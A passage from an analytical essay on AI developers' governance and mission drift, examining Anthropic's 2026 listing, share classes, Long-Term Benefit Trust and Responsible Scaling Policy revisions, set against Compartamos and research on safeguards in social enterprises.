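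Before the listing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Even if it kept everything the listing raised, it would have less than a quarter of what it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or more share sales. Losing a tenth of one quarter's revenue to a safety delay would cost it $1.7 billion, more than its operating loss for the whole nine months. Anyone interested in the mission should ask the question that Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests for investors: whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

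### Five classes of shares

Companies often list with two classes of shares, one for the public and one with extra votes for the founders, but Anthropic has five classes. The table is based on Anthropic's prospectus and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
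| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

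The founders' percentage of the vote can't shrink, because the Class F share gains votes as the number of Class A shares grows. If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic issues another 5 billion Class A shares, that rises to about 15.06 billion. The prospectus warns buyers that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote."

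The founders decide by majority how to cast this vote, so any four of the seven are enough, as *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out. If there is no majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Public shareholders would therefore have real influence only when the founders were divided. If the founders disagreed about how much revenue to give up for safety, the decision might pass to people who mostly bought the shares to make money.

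The founders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic added these votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. The extra votes also let the founders give away their wealth without losing control. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of them.

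Amazon and Google have no votes, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power, which gave Microsoft a great deal of influence at OpenAI.

### What the trust can do

The trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions. Ortutay, however, reports that the trust elects only three directors on its own, while the other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

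Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run such a committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee, which can limit the trust's control.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus states explicitly that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask the directors they had chosen to block the action.

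The people who can overrule the trust have changed. An early criticism, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. In June 2026, a supermajority of investors could still end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, which let the company turn the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes agreed. The investors' power probably came from the separate trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

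Since the listing, insiders seem to hold the power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders do so if the employees join them. The employees presumably take part through their Class E shares, which Popular AI says carry votes on "specified protections." The larger the majority of employees required, the better protected the trust is. A simple majority would be easy to reach if the staff were as united as OpenAI's were behind Sam Altman in 2023.

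### If the trust and the founders disagreed

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would greatly increase its sales, but the trustees believe it isn't safe to release. They can't order a delay, so they urge the directors they elected to vote against the release. Three of them do, but the three directors elected by the founders vote for it, so the seventh director has to decide.

If the seventh director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trust could replace its own three directors, but they already agree with it. The trust could remove the seventh director only with the nominating committee's consent.

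If the seventh director sides with the trust, the board blocks the release, and the founders can't dismiss the directors who outvoted them. The founders would have to appeal to the staff. Four founders could cast the Class F vote against the trust, and if enough employees joined them, the trust would lose. The employees would vote while the share price fell and colleagues talked about leaving, and they might not have seen the evidence that worried the trustees. Trustees who expected to lose this vote might give in beforehand.

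The trust therefore wins only if the seventh director supports it and too few employees support the founders. An empty seat would also weaken the trust. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, left five weeks later, and nobody had replaced him by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive break ties.

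So for more than four months the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but did not use it. Finding a suitable director can take time, and the trustees may not have expected a dispute. But if they had thought they might soon have to overrule the founders, they would surely have hurried.

### Protection from shareholders

The new structure rules out the takeover in Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general votes and no say over the directors elected by the trust. The directors therefore don't need to abandon a costly commitment to keep their jobs.

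Some protection would remain after the founders left. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company. The board would then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need years to replace all the directors that shareholders elect. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL adds that even if an outsider obtained the trust's share, Anthropic's rules would require directors to follow its public benefit provisions.

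Anthropic says it designed the trust to minimize the trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance, so that they can judge independently whether the company is balancing profit and public benefit properly. In this respect the trust is better designed than the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI loses value whenever a safety decision hurts the share price.

Anthropic's case for the founders' extra votes is weaker. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." That may be true, but extra votes protect whatever founders want, and many founders with no social mission keep them too. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled Facebook's parent company through shares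 with extra votes, and the company still rewrote its mission.

### Dependence on founders, employees and managers

The founders' wealth is a limited problem, though their pledges to give away 80% of their shares don't remove it. Each would still have almost $4 billion at the offer price, and few people would risk a catastrophe to turn $4 billion into $5 billion. But a founder who plans to spend the other $16 billion on curing diseases has a good reason to want a high share price. So does anyone who cares about the Public Benefit Fund, whose 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price.

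An ordinary engineer's shares in the company may be worth more than everything else she owns. Employees' votes could help overrule the trust, and their resignations could damage the company under any set of rules. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, so they may protect the mission better than outside investors would. But the structure gives the deciding vote to people with a large financial interest in the outcome.

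The trustees have a different weakness. They depend on managers for information. As of October, their chair ran a global health organization and the others were the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One of the five seats was empty. They are capable, but none is known mainly for research on controlling AI systems. Paul Christiano, who is known for that research, was among the first trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

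Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, observed in mid-2026 that the expertise of the trustees at the time covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If Anthropic's managers told the trustees that a model was safe, the trustees would struggle to show that it wasn't.

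Corporate law scholars disagree about whether the trust has too little power or too much. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told Ortutay that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point, because it can't determine directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of them. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry more about guardians nobody can remove. Their main example, as Gioino describes it, is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

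In 2021 that board refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever shares by American states followed. Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter see the failed dismissal of Altman as a similar case, because the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats.

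Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because investors could end the trust if it went too far. He called this power a "kill switch" and expected it to make the trustees back off before a crisis. Three companies are too few to establish his theory, and he acknowledges that Anthropic's version is untested. But if Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved the power to end the trust from investors to founders and employees. The trustees would still have a reason to be careful, but they would now have to fear the same people they are supposed to check.

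### Revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy

A structure that keeps shareholders out is not evidence of how the people inside behave. Anthropic's most specific safety promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before the company trains or releases it. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models by level of risk, with stricter requirements at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, until they caught up. The board had to consult the trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent.

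In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It kept the promise to pause but replaced some fixed requirements with more general standards, and it extended the time between routine tests from three months to six. It also began requiring written reports justifying its decisions about each model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic said its first year under the policy had shown that some rules were too rigid, and it admitted small breaches, such as finishing one set of tests three days late. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates developers' safety policies, called the new version a step backward because vaguer thresholds make it easier for a company to decide that it has complied.

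Anthropic narrowed the policy again in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The security standard for that class of model no longer required Anthropic to protect against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that this exception might cover many employees and that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it took effect.

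Any company would find it hard to guard against its own trusted employees, so the narrower promise may have been more honest. But the timing suggests that Anthropic changed the rule because it couldn't yet meet it. On the other hand, Anthropic applied the rest of that level's stricter safeguards to Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It said it would consider a delay mainly if it was leading the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised regular public reports on its models' risks, outside review of some of those reports, and a public list of safety goals. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors rushed ahead.

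Chris Painter of the evaluator METR welcomed the reports. But he worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's explanation is less convincing because it already applied in 2023, when the company had competitors and anyone could have predicted that some of them would not pause. Anthropic can reply that it had hoped rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, and that few went as far. That is a real change in circumstances, but Anthropic also had far more revenue to lose by 2026. Its business and its mission, as Anthropic understands it, both favored dropping the promise, so it's impossible to tell from the decision which mattered more.

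This is the best evidence of drift at Anthropic so far, because the original promise had a date and ruled something out. But it is evidence about a commitment, and to show drift in conduct, a critic would need to find a model that Anthropic trained or released when the 2023 policy would have required it to wait. The new risk reports might make such a case easier to find. Dario Amodei's list of costly decisions includes a model that the company delayed, which is some evidence against drift in conduct.

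The listing can't have directly caused the revision, since Anthropic didn't file for it until June. The revision doesn't test the trust's majority either, because Anthropic announced that majority two months later. It would be most useful to know what the trustees advised when the board consulted them. If they objected and the board went ahead, the trust had little power over a central safety question. If they agreed, their reasons would show how they weigh safety against staying competitive.

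### Compared with the Compartamos listing

Anthropic had a better financial reason to list its shares than Compartamos, which received no money from its own listing. Anthropic sold new shares and needs the money to pay for computing. Its October prospectus also provided for sales by existing shareholders, but left the number of shares blank.

Compartamos's listing also ended the three development organizations' majority, whereas Anthropic's listing gave its founders a majority of the general votes. But relying on votes alone is risky, because Compartamos's social owners never used theirs to lower interest rates.

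The new investors in both Compartamos and Anthropic paid prices that made sense only if the business kept growing. Anthropic's new investors can't vote for faster growth, but they can refuse to buy more shares the next time it needs money. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell if Anthropic put investors ahead of its mission. They could calculate roughly how much Compartamos overcharged each borrower, but Anthropic's accounts contain no comparable figure for safety.

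| | Compartamos, April 2007 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About $450 million for 30% of the company | $81.3 billion for roughly 6% |
| New money or sale by owners | Sale by owners only | New money, with sales by existing holders also allowed |
| Who held control | Three development organizations before the sale, no single group afterwards | A trust that elects most directors, and founders with 50.1% of general votes |
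| Who gained | The charity, ACCION, the IFC, managers and private investors | The company, founders, employees, earlier investors and the Public Benefit Fund |
| Price paid by new investors | 27 times annual profit | About 22 times annual revenue, at the third quarter's rate |
| What could measure the mission | Interest rates, and how many poor women borrowed | Releases delayed, sales refused and computing power spent on safety |

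## Do AI developers drift because they are hybrids or because they compete?

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Jared Kaplan defended Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause by saying competitors were "blazing ahead". He was blaming the race between developers, not the company's investors or structure. If he is right, an ordinary company in the same position would also have loosened its commitments, and a better-designed trust might not have helped.

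Competition probably explains more of the weakening of safety commitments than hybrid structure does, because Google, Meta and Microsoft were never hybrids and weakened theirs too. It explains less of the weakening of OpenAI's promises on profit and nonprofit control, which ordinary companies never made. The two causes are hard to separate, because developers need so much capital partly to keep up with their rivals' spending.

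### How a race can loosen commitments

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each could first spend three months testing for dangerous abilities. The table shows what one of them would earn over the following year.

| | Its rival tests | Its rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| It doesn't test | $13 billion | $10 billion |

Testing costs the developer $4 billion whatever the rival does. But a rule that made both test would cost each only $1 billion, because each would earn $9 billion instead of $10 billion.

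A developer that would give up $5 billion for safety runs safety tests whatever its rival does. One that would give up $2 billion skips the tests but supports a rule requiring both companies to run them. One that would give up nothing skips the tests and opposes the rule. An outsider who sees only the skipped tests can't tell a developer that cares somewhat about safety from one that doesn't care at all.

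A social mission still matters because it can increase how much a developer is willing to lose to keep a commitment. Dependence on investors can reduce that amount again, which is roughly what happened in microfinance. Competition instead increases how much the developer loses by keeping the commitment.

If hybrid structure is the main cause of drift, we would expect ordinary companies to rarely need to abandon a commitment, since they make only those that suit their business. We would expect hybrids to loosen theirs around the time they raise money, change legal form or go public, and to keep looking for ways around a rule even if it binds their rivals. If competition is the main cause, we would expect companies of every legal form to loosen similar commitments at about the same time, and many of them to welcome a rule that binds everyone.

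### The record of Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google was an ordinary company when it featured its motto, "Don't be evil", in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. As Ortutay notes, the motto was not legally binding, and it was too vague to test. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software that analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, Google made a much more specific pledge not to build AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, and two of its executives explained the new policy partly by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

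Other developers had already moved in the same direction. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies, and Anthropic began supplying Claude to them through the contractor Palantir. So two hybrids and two ordinary companies loosened their restrictions within about 13 months, and a hybrid went first. This fits the competition explanation well, though all four may just have been responding to the same wealthy customer.

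The developers did not all loosen their limits equally. Anthropic later refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. A hybrid can evidently keep some commitments despite serious consequences, even when a competitor could take the business.

Microsoft and Meta both cut back groups that worked on responsible AI. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of a team that helped its product designers apply the company's ethical principles. Platformer reported that an executive had earlier told the team that top leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. OpenAI later did something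 similar when it spread the work of its Superalignment team across other groups. The changes at Microsoft and Meta came within about a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but Microsoft was also cutting thousands of other jobs.

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, began as a hybrid and became an ordinary company. Musk founded it in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. xAI also announced a $6 billion funding round that May, so investors may have influenced the decision, though none is known to have asked for it. The change altered what xAI's directors owed the public, but it doesn't show that the company treated safety differently afterwards.

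### A comparison of four developers

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has formal ethical oversight, but the oversight barely affects its decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. Under ethics suppression, the people overseeing ethics may be sincere and have enough staff, yet have no time or authority to stop a release.

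Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and sorted the evidence by hand under five headings: the company's ethics structures, those structures' authority over decisions, competitive pressure, the ability of staff to raise concerns or delay a product, and the outcome. All four companies had visible commitments and review processes. But their ethics staff often had only an advisory role, and faster product cycles left less time for review.

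Since three of the four are ordinary companies, the study suggests that ethical oversight can lose influence even in companies that aren't hybrids. It is much weaker evidence that competition was the reason. Frimpong chose these companies partly because they had public controversies and faced strong competitive pressure. The study includes no developer that kept its commitments under pressure and none that faced little competition, so it can't show how often competitive pressure leads to drift.

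Frimpong acknowledges other limits. A single researcher interpreted all the documents, which were public, and interviewed nobody inside the companies.

Some of the evidence also fits the argument poorly. Google dismissed the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in December 2020 and February 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT set off the race to release chatbots. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, so the Microsoft case is better evidence of the pressure on the company than of its effects.

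A better study would compare how long each developer tested its models before a rival's major release with how long it tested them afterward. If hybrids and ordinary companies shortened their tests by the same amount, legal form would seem to matter little. If the amounts differed, legal form still might not be the cause, because founders choose it, much as microfinance lenders chose whether to convert. Founders who care more about safety may both choose a hybrid structure and test for longer.

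### Which commitments does competition weaken?

Competition doesn't weaken every commitment. Ortutay reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models once answered almost any question, even a dangerous one, but have become much more cautious. Competition between the two companies was growing at the time. A bank or hospital that buys a chatbot doesn't want it to explain how to make a weapon, so refusing such requests can help sales. Sarah Kreps of Cornell wonders whether the companies will rethink these guardrails as they compete with Chinese open-source models that answer whatever people ask.

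*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how competition could even strengthen safety, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He reports this from experience and gives no figures.

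His account is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy at little expense, such as publishing safety research. It's less plausible for long delays. Publishing more research may help a rival attract better staff, but if it copies a three-month delay, it also loses three months of sales. So competition is most likely to weaken the commitments that slow a company down.

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy: a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic may therefore have improved its competitors' safety practices while leaving them less time to apply those practices.

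### Proposals to slow down together

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company attached two conditions: that global peers agree and that someone can enforce the agreement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into a plan that September. Developers would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, to check whether the developers were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed on its own to giving evaluators this access but made the limits on pace depend on others. *AI leaders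 join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies joined the call.

OpenAI made its own proposal on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to require adequate safeguards before anyone moves past each limit. But in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

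OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a week earlier that such limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026)). A model that consistently gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Developers could calculate this easily if they agreed on the text to use. But training that rewards a model for completing tasks can make it much more capable without improving its predictions, so a developer might stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

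Both companies' proposals assume that a developer can do little by slowing down if its rivals don't. Mowshowitz finds the same view in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company accepts outside evaluators but treats the rest of the plan as useless unless the whole industry joins. Anthropic also writes in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it can automate its own AI research.

The argument is partly right. If a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, customers and talented staff will move to the careless ones. But a leading developer that delays briefly loses only part of its lead. A company that is four months ahead can pause for a month to test and still be three months ahead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his September essay. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had struggled against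 OpenAI that summer, so its lead may have been small.

Anthropic has also slowed down alone at least once, delaying the training of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This shows that a developer can delay training somewhat without an agreement. It is weaker evidence of the company's priorities, because a stolen model would also have been a commercial disaster.

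A developer that calls for everyone to slow down gives up nothing if the others refuse. The call may also bring good publicity, and Bloomberg notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as so good that they are dangerous. An agreement to slow down could even be profitable, because developers could spend less on computing and the leaders might keep their positions. Agreements between competitors to limit what they make can break antitrust law for this reason, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

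Support for a joint rule is therefore good evidence of concern for safety only if the rule would work against the company's own interests. Amodei's November essay partly passes this test. He calls for legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, although automating research is central to Anthropic's business plan. This is how a developer would behave if it cared about safety but was unwilling to fall behind.

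Anthropic has a mixed record on AI safety bills. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. After lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

If a law slows every developer equally, the companies' conduct will be a much better test of whether competition caused their drift than their essays are. If competition was the cause, the companies that blamed it should restore the promises they dropped, or at least stop asking for exceptions. If they instead find new reasons to move faster, pressure from investors or their leaders' ambitions will look like a better explanation.

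### Where the microfinance comparison weakens

Microfinance lenders without shareholders can also go wrong, as Morocco's nonprofits did. But AI developers differ from microfinance lenders in ways that affect how likely drift is or how easily anyone could notice it.

AI developers need far more money than lenders such as Compartamos did, which makes drift more likely. Anthropic's share sale raised about 180 times as much as Compartamos's, and very few investors can supply that much. A few million dollars in extra grants could have replaced the profits that Compartamos kept while it was a charity, but no donor could do the same for a leading AI developer. The size of AI developers also attracts journalists, regulators and lawsuits, so outsiders may learn more about them than they did about most lenders.

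Some developers also treat being at the frontier as part of their mission. Lansing quotes the document in which Anthropic sets out its AI model's values. The document describes the company's strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier". A lender to the poor doesn't need to beat its rivals, because its mission succeeds if another lender reaches the same villages with cheaper loans. A developer that must stay at the frontier can defend almost any concession that keeps it there, which makes drift more likely and harder to distinguish from loyalty to the mission.

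The bet depends on the belief that careful developers can build powerful AI safely. Amodei believes this and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts it without really arguing for it. If the belief is wrong, a careful company at the frontier may still be better than a careless one, but it would also add to the danger.

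Drift is less likely at an AI company in one respect, because its founders and staff would suffer along with everyone else in a catastrophe, whereas the owners of Compartamos did not have to borrow at 100% interest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who take that warning seriously have a selfish reason to be careful. But the reason is weaker than it looks, because a founder shares the danger with eight billion people and the profits with far fewer. He may also think a rival would create the same danger if he stopped.

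Other differences affect only how hard drift is to detect. Researchers could interview the women Compartamos hoped to serve, but they can't survey everyone AI may affect, many of whom have never used it or are not yet born. They can still study particular groups, such as workers whose jobs have changed or victims of AI-assisted fraud. Companies could help by reporting on these groups as carefully as they report to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, finds that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public.

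Even the aim is hard to measure. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) shows that the leading developers define artificial general intelligence differently. OpenAI's definition compares AI with people at economically valuable work, while Google's compares the two at cognitive tasks. Outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether a developer has reached its goal or is endangering anyone in pursuing it.

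The worst harms from AI may also come suddenly. High interest rates hurt borrowers every month, so critics had years to collect evidence against Compartamos, and it could then lower its rates. A developer that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it does, its record will look the same as if it had taken no risk. Outsiders would have to look for drift in skipped tests, ignored warnings and near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face, and companies can keep most of these secret.

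## Which safeguards have worked in hybrids, and would they suit AI developers?

Outsiders can seldom see when an AI developer skips a test or has a near miss, so safeguards inside the company matter a great deal. Researchers have studied several such safeguards in social enterprises and foundation-owned companies. Most of the studies describe only a few organizations, often ones that survived, so they can't show what would have happened without the safeguard.

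Two safeguards seem worth adopting anyway: a written limit that managers cannot change on their own, and inspection by outsiders whom managers cannot dismiss. Both take fairly few resources and address failures that AI developers have already had. Debt tied to the mission is ingenious, but it would need lenders far more generous than AI developers are likely to find.

### Separate staff who have to agree

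In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) used data from 2003 to 2007 to study French work-integration enterprises, which employ and train long-term unemployed people. They tested how a founding team's early emphasis on the social mission affected the enterprises' social results. The emphasis improved those results directly, but it also made the enterprises less productive, which hurt their social results.

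Suppose an enterprise employs 40 people and 20 of them go on to find other jobs. It then gives everyone more time with social workers, and the share who find jobs rises from 50% to 60%. But if lost sales mean it can employ only 30 people, just 18 find jobs.

To learn how enterprises avoid this trap, Battilana and colleagues compared case studies. In one effective approach, social workers and production supervisors worked in separate groups but met regularly. The evidence for these meetings is weaker than the evidence on founders because it comes only from the case studies. Enterprises whose staff already got on well may also have found it easier to hold them.

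Some scholars would expect the approach to fail. Wolf and Mair cite Cornforth, who writes on the governance of social enterprises, as arguing that compromise between competing demands is more likely to cause conflict than to prevent drift. They add that an organization can lose sight of its mission while constantly trying to satisfy everyone. A long series of reasonable compromises could have that effect if the social workers gave way slightly more often than the supervisors.

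Separate groups mainly guard against drift caused by changes in staff. Even if most new recruits care more about products than safety, some people still have the job of defending the mission. To adopt this safeguard, an AI developer would need to give a safety group its own managers, budget and computing power, and require it to meet with the product team before each major release. OpenAI did the opposite when it spread the work of its Superalignment team across other groups.

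The meeting would also need a rule for deadlocks. A production supervisor in a French enterprise has a reason to listen to the social workers, because he needs workers who are well enough to work. But a product team can release a model without the safety group's help. Unless a release must wait until both groups agree or the board decides, the product team, which has a deadline, will usually get its way.

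### Limits that trigger a correction

In *Bowing Before Dual Gods* (2017), Smith and Besharov followed the first ten years of Digital Divide Data, the Cambodian company that Battilana calls Digital Data Divide. It hires disadvantaged young people to do data entry, helps pay for their education and prepares them for better jobs. Smith and Besharov conducted 34 interviews, observed board meetings and collected more than 3,000 documents. They use "guardrails" to mean the goals, jobs, expertise and outside relationships that the company attached to each of its two missions.

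In 2005 the company's leaders set separate three-year goals for the business and the social mission. The business goal was to increase revenue by 40% a year, to $1 million. The social goals were to develop 400 young leaders and move another 100 data-entry workers into better-paid jobs. The company also began reporting its business and charitable activities separately, so that the board could see what each cost.

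When the board reviewed the goals in 2008, the business was covering its operating costs and employed nearly 500 people. But it had made little progress in spreading its model elsewhere, and the directors called for a renewed focus on social impact. The review had a fixed date, so it could happen without anyone first suspecting drift or accusing a colleague of it.

Smith and Besharov saw the company's emphasis swing between its missions three times, and each swing was shorter and milder than the one before, which suggests that its leaders were learning. But the study covers a single successful company and no enterprises that had similar guardrails and failed. One of its authors was also a friend of the founder. The company also had a financial reason to correct course, because in 2008 the Skoll Foundation gave it $1 million to expand its social impact.

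The company also kept reinterpreting its mission. At first it had hiring quotas for disabled people, orphans, abused women and rural migrants. By 2007 it was recruiting through a partner that looked for people who were both very poor and highly skilled. Smith and Besharov treat this as healthy adaptation. A stricter observer might call it drift, since some of the people the company set out to help probably no longer qualified.

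In *The Tightrope of Hybridity* (Pache and Zicari, 2025), Anne-Claire Pache says swings between profit and purpose can work but are not ideal. Such swings would be much more dangerous at an AI developer. Digital Divide Data could hire more poor people in 2009 to make up for its neglect in 2006, but a developer that neglects safety for three years may cause harm it can't undo.

Guardrails make a vague mission more specific, and they help new managers who do not share the founders' assumptions. In 2015 a former corporate executive joined Digital Divide Data as president and asked, "What are my guardrails?" In response, the leaders wrote down the social limits within which he could pursue growth. An AI developer could write a similar document with numerical limits. For instance, it could promise to use at least a fifth of its computing power for safety research, and to launch no new products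 in any quarter after the share fell below that.

Wolf and Mair recommend dividing a broad purpose into "small wins", which are concrete results of moderate importance. They offer this as theory and do not test it. An AI developer might, for example, aim to have monitoring software running by March on every internal test of a new model. An outsider could check that much more easily than progress toward benefiting humanity.

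A company must not be able to drop a limit as soon as it becomes expensive. Anthropic's promise to pause training had a clear consequence, but its board could drop the promise after merely consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a limit would last only if Anthropic needed the trust's consent to change it. OpenAI could give the same power to its Foundation's safety committee. Requiring a year's public notice of any change would also help, because a company could not then weaken the rule just before releasing a particular model.

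### Partners outside the company

Tommaso Ramus and Antonino Vaccaro spent five years studying two Italian waste-management enterprises that employed immigrants, former prisoners and other people who struggled to find work. Both had neglected their social purpose under financial pressure in the early 2000s. IESE Insight's *How to stay true to social goals under economic pressures* calls them Alpha and Beta.

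Alpha looked for nonprofits, public bodies and volunteer groups that shared its original aims. It planned projects with them, carried the projects out and reported back to them on the results. Alpha recovered its social mission. Beta also measured and published its social results, but without such partners. Its staff grew skeptical of the reports, which came to look like marketing, and its president eventually admitted that it could "probably transform into a traditional for-profit venture without changing anything."

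Ramus and Vaccaro (2017) argue in *Stakeholders matter* that the partners helped people inside Alpha return to values they had abandoned and act on them. Publishing the results then reinforced the change and showed it to outsiders. Beta published its results without first changing what its staff did.

This comparison is more informative than the story of a single survivor, because both enterprises were in the same industry, faced similar pressure and published social reports. But Alpha's managers chose to look for partners, and managers willing to make that effort may already have been more determined to recover.

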